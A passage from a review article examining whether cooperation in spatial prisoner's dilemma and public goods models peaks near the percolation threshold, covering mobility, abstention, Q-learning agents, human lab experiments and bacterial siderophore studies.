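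Players in this model move, then play, then copy, so they carry no income with them. The sequence is the same on the lattice when players move after copying, and there too cooperation at very low mobility needed a density close to the threshold. But lattice players who carried their income with them could cooperate far below the threshold.

Whether defectors survive depends on the players' body size. In one set of runs, where each player had roughly ten others within reach, cooperators eventually took over when the players' bodies covered less than about 37 per cent of the area. When the bodies covered more, both strategies survived, with cooperators making up about 85 per cent of the population near that threshold. The proposed explanation is that large bodies block each other's movement, so players keep meeting the same neighbours. When players had no size, the two strategies never coexisted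 permanently.

### Moving towards better neighbours

Players who choose where to go can do better than players who move at random. In *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions* (Helbing and Yu, 2009), each player tested the empty places within a certain range and moved to the one with the highest expected income. The player then usually copied its best-earning neighbour, but sometimes it instead took a random strategy, moved to a random place, or did both, depending on the version of the model.

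In the harshest version, all players began as defectors. In each round, random changes turned only 1 in 400 defectors into cooperators, but about 1 in 20 cooperators into defectors. Defection prevailed for a very long time, until a large enough group of cooperators formed by chance and cooperation spread quickly through most of the population. Cooperation did not spread like this when players copied others but made no deliberate moves.

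The model works because, in the usual prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators who stay together earn more in total (2R) than a cooperator and a defector do (T + S). When a defector enters a group, nearby cooperators can leave and regroup elsewhere. The defector ends up at the edge of a smaller group, where it often copies a cooperator who earns more.

Yu and Helbing (2009), in *Game Theoretical Interactions of Moving Agents*, used a density of 0.6 for the same kind of model. That is almost exactly the site percolation threshold, but they fixed the density in advance, so their choice is not evidence that cooperation peaks there. They also note that reversing the order of moving and copying changes the dynamics.

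Later studies question how general the result is. *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* calls testing every empty place in advance a strong requirement, and bases movement on the outcome of the last interaction instead. *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2013) reports that the original rule promotes cooperation only for some combinations of interaction distance and migration distance. Under the Fermi rule, however, the whole population could cooperate at any migration distance if random copying was frequent enough.

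The density that favours cooperation also depends on why players move. In Cong, Wu and colleagues' *Evolution of Cooperation Driven by Reputation-Based Migration* (2012), players leave neighbourhoods with poor reputations, which helps cooperation when the population is relatively dense. This is possibly because players need neighbours whose reputations they can judge, but this rule differs from the income-based rules in too many ways to be sure.

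*Involution Game with Migration and Spatial Heterogeneity of Social Resources* (Li, Ge and Shi, 2026) tests density directly in a model of a different dilemma, in which players compete for a fixed resource with either low or high effort. High effort wins a larger share but doesn't increase the resource, so low effort counts as cooperation. When resources were equal everywhere, about 25 per cent of players chose low effort at a density of 0.2, 1 per cent did at 0.3, and none did at higher densities.

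They tested no density below 0.2, so the data show a decline with crowding but cannot show whether there is a peak below that. The percolation threshold should not matter much in this model, because players can copy others anywhere on the lattice and move next to them. They also describe the effect of migration inconsistently, saying in one place that it suppresses high effort and in others that it causes it.

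### Declining to play

A player can also avoid exploitation by staying put and refusing to play. In the voluntary prisoner's dilemma, a third strategy, abstaining, gives both players in an encounter a small fixed payoff σ between 0 and 1. On a full square lattice, the incomes make the three strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The table shows two neighbouring players who are otherwise surrounded by abstainers, with σ = 0.55 and b = 1.65.

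| The two players | Their incomes | Income of an abstainer with four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 1.65 each | 2.2 |
| Two cooperators | 2.65 each | 2.2 |
| A cooperator and a defector | 1.65 and 3.3 | 2.2 |

Abstainers therefore spread among defectors, cooperators spread among abstainers, and defectors spread among cooperators. But a single defector among abstainers earns 2.2, the same as they do. Under the Fermi rule, it may still copy an abstainer, which lets the cycle continue. If players copy only those who earn more, it remains a defector.

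Cardinot, O'Riordan and colleagues found in *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma* (2019) that such trapped defectors stopped cooperators from forming large groups, and cooperators died out on a full lattice. Movement solved this problem on lattices with empty sites. When two moving defectors meet, they earn nothing from each other, so abstainers can convert them, and cooperators can then spread among the abstainers.

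In the main model, players start out split equally among the three strategies and use the Fermi rule with a noise of 0.1. After deciding whether to copy, a player may move to an adjacent empty place, and is more likely to do so if its average payoff per neighbour is below the average around it.

| Density | Usual outcome with movement |
|---|---|
| 0.59 or more, but below 1 | All three strategies survive for most payoffs |
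| Between 0.59 and about 0.10 | Full cooperation becomes easier as density falls |
| About 0.10 | Either all cooperators or all abstainers |
| 0.05 or less | Abstainers take over |

The best density for cooperators in this model is therefore far below the percolation threshold. When Cardinot and colleagues stopped the players from moving, the best density under the Fermi rule was always above the threshold, and populations below it quickly froze. Movement, rather than abstention alone, therefore made sparse lattices favourable, probably because cooperators could reach separate groups of abstainers without a spanning cluster.

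When players could move, the results were similar if they copied only those who earned more, but the outcomes below the threshold shifted to densities about 0.05 lower. In the two-strategy game on a lattice with fixed players, by contrast, allowing players to copy worse earners could move the peak a long way.

### Abstainers and vacancies

An abstainer and a vacancy both leave a neighbour with one fewer partner, but they affect the rest of the lattice differently, and the effect also depends on the game. In the optional public goods game, a group divides its pool only among members who take part, and each abstainer receives a fixed payoff.

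| | Vacancy | Abstainer in the prisoner's dilemma | Abstainer in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a neighbour who plays | 0 | σ | None directly |
| Makes the group that shares the pool smaller | Yes | Does not apply | Yes |
| Leaves a place to move into | Yes | No | No |
| Can take up and pass on a strategy | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters most for percolation. Suppose players fill 70 per cent of a square lattice and a third of them abstain. Those willing to play occupy only 47 per cent of the sites, too few to span the lattice if they are placed at random. But abstainers can copy their neighbours, so strategies can still spread through clusters that include them. The density to compare with the percolation threshold for the spread of strategies is therefore that of all players, 70 per cent.

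Cardinot and colleagues give another reason to treat abstaining and moving as different choices. A player can abstain even when it has no empty place to move to, whereas moving becomes harder as the population grows denser and empty places become scarcer.

### Optional public goods games

*Coupled dynamics of mobility and pattern formation in optional public goods games* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2012) combined abstention with movement on a lattice where each place has eight neighbours. Each player earned its income from one group of up to nine members, and abstainers received an income of 1. Cooperators and defectors tended to leave if their recent income was negative. They also had a small probability of moving at random, called free-floating.

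With a synergy factor of r = 2.5, more random movement lowered both the best density for cooperation and the level of cooperation at that density. When the free-floating probability was 0.01, cooperation peaked at a density of 0.28, where nearly everyone cooperated. When the probability was 0.1, cooperation peaked at 0.86, at a density of about 0.1.

Faster movement did the most damage on sparse lattices. Zhong and colleagues fitted a formula to the cooperation levels at several densities, which gives these values:

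| Density | f_C, free-floating probability 0.01 | f_C, free-floating probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The site percolation threshold for a square lattice with eight neighbours is about 0.41. In the simulations, the largest cluster grew sharply between densities of 0.3 and 0.5, so cooperation peaked before most players had joined one cluster. Zhong and colleagues suggest that dissatisfied players on a sparse lattice can move away from defectors, and wandering abstainers then convert those defectors. Once nearly all players are in one cluster, defectors can reach cooperators more easily.

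Smaller groups probably also contribute to this result. If players were spread at random, a group at a density of 0.28 would average 3.2 members, compared with nine on a full lattice. With r = 2.5, a contributor would get back 0.77 of each unit contributed in a group of average size, compared with 0.28 in a group of nine. The return would be higher if some members abstained. The simulations do not separate the effect of group size from the effects of movement and clustering.

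Cooperation also declines at densities below the peak for a different reason than it does among fixed players in the ordinary game. At a free-floating probability of 0.01, no defectors remained at densities below 0.28. Cooperators declined there because abstainers increased, since a cooperator without partners earns only what an abstainer does. In Cardinot and colleagues' sparsest populations, everyone likewise ended up abstaining.

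## Do learning programs, people and microbes show the same peak?

So far, the evidence for a peak near the percolation threshold comes from models in which players copy each other. Programs that learn only from their own payoffs cooperate most on the sparsest lattices. If they can choose to copy their best-earning neighbour and they move slowly, cooperation peaks near the threshold. No experiment with people seems to have varied the share of empty sites, and people copy higher earners weakly, if at all. In bacteria, density affects cooperation mainly by changing how many cells can use what a cooperator produces.

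### Learning from one's own payoffs

Mangold and colleagues replaced copying with Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards which action to take. Each player keeps its own table of scores, with one score Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The state is the strategy the player used last time. On its turn, the player usually takes the action with the highest score in its present state, but with a small probability ε it acts at random. It then plays its neighbours, earns π and updates the score of the action it took:

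new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + γ × highest Q(s′, ·)]

Here s′ is the state the action leads to, and the last term is the best score available there. The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. Mangold and colleagues used α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8. They call the learning independent because each player updates only its own table, from its own payoffs.

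All scores start at zero. Suppose b = 1.4 and a defector with one cooperating neighbour defects again. It earns 1.4, so its score for defecting rises to 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05. If the neighbour then starts defecting, the player's next defection earns nothing and the score falls to 0.25 × 1.05 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.89. The score keeps falling by 15 per cent with each defection, and once it drops below the score for cooperating, the player tries cooperation.

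In the first version of the model, players had fixed places on a 100 × 100 lattice with random vacancies and could only cooperate or defect. They acted at random 2 per cent of the time. Cooperation rose steadily as the density of players fell, with no peak at an intermediate density.

Mangold and colleagues attribute the high cooperation on sparse lattices to isolation. A player without neighbours never earns anything, so its scores stay at zero and it chooses at random every time. The cooperation level f_C therefore approaches 0.5 as the lattice empties. This happens even if 90 per cent of the players started as cooperators, unlike in the copying models.

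Isolation explains less on fuller lattices. At a density of 0.5, only 6 per cent of players have no neighbours, and they contribute about 0.03 to f_C. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from players with few neighbours, who gain less by defecting. We used the same reasoning to explain the steady decline under myopic updating.

Cooperation also survived at high temptations, where it would die out under the Fermi rule. Mangold and colleagues attribute this to players learning that nobody earns anything when everyone defects. The effect may depend on the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which the payoff for mutual defection is exactly zero. If the payoff were 0.1, a player with one defecting neighbour would have a score for defecting that levelled off at 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 instead of falling towards zero, and would have less reason to try cooperating.

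There was no peak either when these players had a third action, trying to move into an adjacent empty site. At b = 1.4, cooperation still rose as the density of players fell, and how often the moves succeeded had only a weak effect on cooperation.

### Learning when to copy

In the next version, players chose between copying their highest-earning neighbour and trying to move, rather than between cooperating and defecting. The temptation was again 1.4, and players acted at random 15 per cent of the time.

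Cooperation disappeared at almost every combination of density and mobility. It survived mainly when players moved slowly at densities around the percolation threshold of 0.593, and its peak shifted towards that threshold as movement slowed. In one comparison at the threshold, defectors quickly overran the cooperators when every attempted move into a vacancy succeeded. When only 1 attempt in 100 succeeded, clusters of cooperators remained after 100,000 rounds.

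The players in cooperative clusters had mostly learned to copy, while those who had learned to move were mostly defectors. A defector that reaches a cluster can briefly earn more than the cooperators around it, who then copy it. Fast movement gives defectors more opportunities to do this.

This peak is weaker support for the percolation claim than it looks. Players learn when to copy, but the copying follows the fixed imitate-the-best rule. The result also applies to slow-moving players, not stationary ones. Going from no movement to very slow movement abruptly raised cooperation around the threshold and lowered it at lower densities. Mangold and colleagues compare their curves to those of Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon, whose players moved without learning. But in that earlier model, the threshold was roughly the lowest density at which slow-moving cooperators survived, not the density at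 which they did best.

The last version added an option called persist, which leaves the player's strategy and position unchanged. Cooperation increased, and it appeared at densities just below the threshold, where slow-moving players had previously all defected.

An invented example shows how persisting can help. A defector at the edge of a cluster touches two cooperators and earns 2.8. One of these cooperators has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. If this cooperator copies the best earner and none of its other neighbours earns more than 2.8, it becomes a defector and exposes the cooperators behind it. If it persists, it still earns 2, and the cooperators behind it have no neighbouring defector to copy. Players who persist thus shield those who copy, and in return they earn more than they would alone or among defectors.

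Mangold and colleagues call this relationship symbiosis. They infer it from snapshots in which the cooperative clusters consist of both kinds of player. They did not test it, for example by preventing players at the edges from persisting.

### Other learning agents

No other learning study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the share of empty sites. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) is typical in placing one agent on every site of a square lattice. The public goods studies in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) examine topics such as the synergy factor, rewards, reputation and the option to abstain. In one of them, cooperation jumped abruptly at two values of the synergy factor, which is a different variable from density.

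*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to the question because its agents learn where to move. But the density and the cooperation level are both fixed, since the model always has 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches, and agents cannot change type. Several agents can share a patch.

Some researchers have replaced simple learners with language models. *NetworkGames* (2025) gave these models different personalities and found that the long-range shortcuts in small-world networks made cooperation less stable. This finding is about the pattern of links rather than the number of empty places.

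### Do people copy higher earners?

The percolation explanation requires successful strategies to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Two large laboratory experiments on full networks found no sign that people copy their successful neighbours.

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 volunteers on a virtual 13 × 13 lattice, where each played a weak prisoner's dilemma with eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents and defecting against a cooperator paid 10, which corresponds to b = 1.43. Players kept the same neighbours for 47 rounds, changed neighbours every round for the next 60, and then had fixed neighbours again for 58. After each round they saw what their neighbours had done and earned. Cooperation started above 50 per cent and fell to about 20 per cent, close to the level with changing neighbours.

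More than 70 per cent of choices matched what a player copying the best earner would have done, but with only two actions, many matches happen by chance. When Grujić and colleagues shuffled the players' positions a thousand times, keeping each person's sequence of choices, they found about as many matches.

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the test with 1,229 people and the same payoffs. They put 625 people on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. On both networks, cooperation fell from around 60 to around 30 per cent over 51 rounds.

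That level alone does not rule out copying, because simulated players who imitate the best reach about 39 per cent cooperation on a full square lattice with a similar temptation. The participants' choices are better evidence against copying. Participants saw their neighbours' earnings, adjusted for the number of links, but differences in earnings did not predict what they did next. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. People who had just defected responded little to their neighbours, or were even less likely to cooperate when many of them had. The researchers call this behaviour moody conditional cooperation.

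*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) simulated populations of moody players and some who nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. The network neither raised nor lowered cooperation compared with random mixing.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, varied what players could see and found some evidence of copying. They ran nine sessions of 50 rounds, each with 16 people on a 4 × 4 lattice. Players saw their neighbours' earnings in five sessions and only their neighbours' choices in the other four. Overall cooperation was similar, but players who could see earnings were more likely to switch when a neighbour had earned much more.

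Grujić and Lenaerts fitted a statistical model to these choices. In the model, a player who is 10 points behind has about a 44 per cent chance of switching if they can see earnings and a 35 per cent chance if they cannot. Grujić and Lenaerts caution that a large gap in earnings may provoke an emotional reaction instead of deliberate copying.

If this is copying, it is much noisier than in the simulations. Reading the fitted curve as a Fermi rule gives a noise of about 16 points, nearly 80 per cent of what a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earned. In Wang and colleagues' two-player model, the noise was 10 per cent of the equivalent income. The comparison is rough, because the fitted curve gives the chance of switching, not of copying a particular neighbour. But Szabó and colleagues found that cooperators struggle to survive when copying is very noisy, even if the temptation to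 defect is low, so weak imitation among people would not be enough to predict a peak.

Reinforcement learning may describe people better than copying or calculation does. In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) simulated moody conditional cooperators whose tendencies changed under several rules. When players copied higher earners, cooperation usually depended on the network and often collapsed. When they calculated the best response to their neighbours, everyone defected. Only reinforcement learning, in which players repeat actions that earned at least as much as they hoped for, matched the experiments. With moderate hopes, about 30 per cent of players cooperated whatever the network.

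Cimini and Sánchez's model suggests that people are more like Mangold and colleagues' payoff-only learners, who had no peak, than like players using the Fermi rule. But Cimini and Sánchez did not vary density, so their model does not show whether people would have a best density.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same experiment with nine language models on the 2012 networks. It also placed an agent at every node, so it does not show how density affects cooperation. The models cooperated at very different rates. The one closest to the human data cooperated in 29 per cent of choices on the lattice and 31 per cent on the other network, compared with 37 and 41 per cent for people. It also responded to its neighbours differently from people, so even a density peak among such agents would not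 be good evidence of one among people.

### The one experiment with empty places

Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, put 20 people on an 8 × 8 grid in each of four sessions, leaving 44 places empty. People played the prisoner's dilemma with anyone in the eight places around them and could move to an adjacent empty place. Cooperation began at around 40 per cent and settled at around 20 per cent. Cooperators formed small clusters, but these broke up within a few rounds because those at the edges tired of being exploited. Moving did not solve the problem, because a cooperator who moved away from a defector usually moved away from other cooperators too.

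The density was 0.31 in every session, so the experiment could not reveal a peak. It was also below 0.41, the site percolation threshold when players have eight neighbours. Participants could not see what their neighbours earned, so they could not directly copy higher earners.

| Experiment | People | Neighbours on a full network | Share of places filled | Cooperation, start and end | Neighbours' earnings shown |
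|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grujić and colleagues, first part | 169 | 8 | 100% | Above 50%, about 20% | Yes |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 625 and 604 | 4, or 2 to 16 | 100% | About 60%, about 30% | Yes |
| Antonioni and colleagues | 80, in groups of 20 | 8 | 31% | About 40%, about 20% | No |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 144, in groups of 16 | 4 | 100% | About 50%, about 30% | To 80 of the 144 |

A direct test would be feasible. The 25 × 25 lattice of 2012 would need 375 people at a density of 0.6, and fewer at lower densities. Researchers could keep everyone in place, show all earnings and compare densities on both sides of 0.593. The existing data give little reason to expect a large effect. On the network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant trend in cooperation with the number of neighbours. But everyone in that experiment had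 at least two neighbours, and on a square lattice at a density of 0.6, 18 per cent of players would have fewer than two, including 15 per cent with exactly one.

### Bacteria and shared molecules

Strains of bacteria that grow faster leave more descendants. This can spread cooperation or cheating much as copying does, although bacteria do not copy each other's strategies. Many bacteria release molecules that benefit the cells around them. A cell that releases less uses fewer resources to make them and can still use what others release.

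Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2009), in *Density Dependence and Cooperation*, showed theoretically that higher density is relatively unfavourable for cooperation that consists of making a shared good. They tested this with strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that made different amounts of siderophores, molecules that collect iron. Strains that made fewer siderophores did relatively better when cells were more crowded and these strains could more easily exploit their neighbours' siderophores. For cooperation through self-restraint, such as using up a shared resource slowly, the theory predicts that higher density can either help or harm.

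The siderophore result resembles the decline in cooperation on crowded lattices, but percolation is not needed to explain it. Cells and molecules move around in a well-mixed liquid, so cells have no fixed neighbours and no clusters to join up. Higher density puts more cells within reach of each molecule, much as filling a lattice enlarges the groups in a public goods game. The experiment also measured which strain grew faster, not the share of cooperators in a settled population.

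Density can change relations between species for other reasons. *Exploring interspecific interaction variability in microbiota* describes two bacteria that supply each other with useful substances while one of them, *Bacillus megaterium*, is scarce. When *B. megaterium* becomes abundant, it uses up the other species' nutrients, and the other species causes it to form dormant spores.

To test percolation, an experiment would have to keep cells in fixed compartments, leave a known share of compartments empty and let molecules and offspring pass only between adjacent ones. Growing bacteria on a flat surface is not enough, because they fill the gaps as they multiply.

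### From cooperation to social prosperity

Wang and colleagues suggest that their public goods result helps to explain why population density is related to social welfare. They begin with the ethologist John Calhoun's experiments on crowded rats, which became more aggressive and died younger. They mention that sociologists disagree about how much density affects people, but write that world maps and census data "dispel all doubts" that density and welfare are related. Their own results come entirely from simulations, and they do not analyse any census data.

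To apply the result to a real population, researchers would first need a way to measure ρ. It is the share of available places that are occupied, not the number of people per square kilometre reported in a census. The same town might be 95 per cent full if the places are homes and nearly empty if they are square metres of land. Because the model's peak is only 0.03 above the percolation threshold, the definition of a place would determine whether a town was above or below the threshold. Researchers would also need to know who interacts with whom, since people in a crowded city do not necessarily deal with everyone nearby.

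They would then need evidence that people in these populations copy more successful neighbours, a claim for which the laboratory experiments provide at most weak support. They would also have to measure prosperity itself, because people may not earn the most at the density with the highest share of cooperators.

In Zhang and Zhao's model, total welfare could fall without any drop in cooperation. When only cooperators learned where to move, they gathered where the shared resource was plentiful. The number of cooperators was the same as under random movement and the total benefit from the resource was 2 per cent higher, but the harm from crowding more than doubled, and total welfare fell by 20 per cent. Penalising agents during learning for the crowding they caused recovered much of the lost welfare.

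Even if census data showed welfare peaking at a middle density, that would not show that cooperation caused the peak, because prosperous places attract people, and crowding can harm welfare through disease, noise or high rents without affecting cooperation. For a convincing test, researchers would predict the best density from a measured contact network before looking at the welfare data. They would then follow places whose density changed for unrelated reasons, such as a boundary change or a new housing rule, and check whether cooperation changed before prosperity did.
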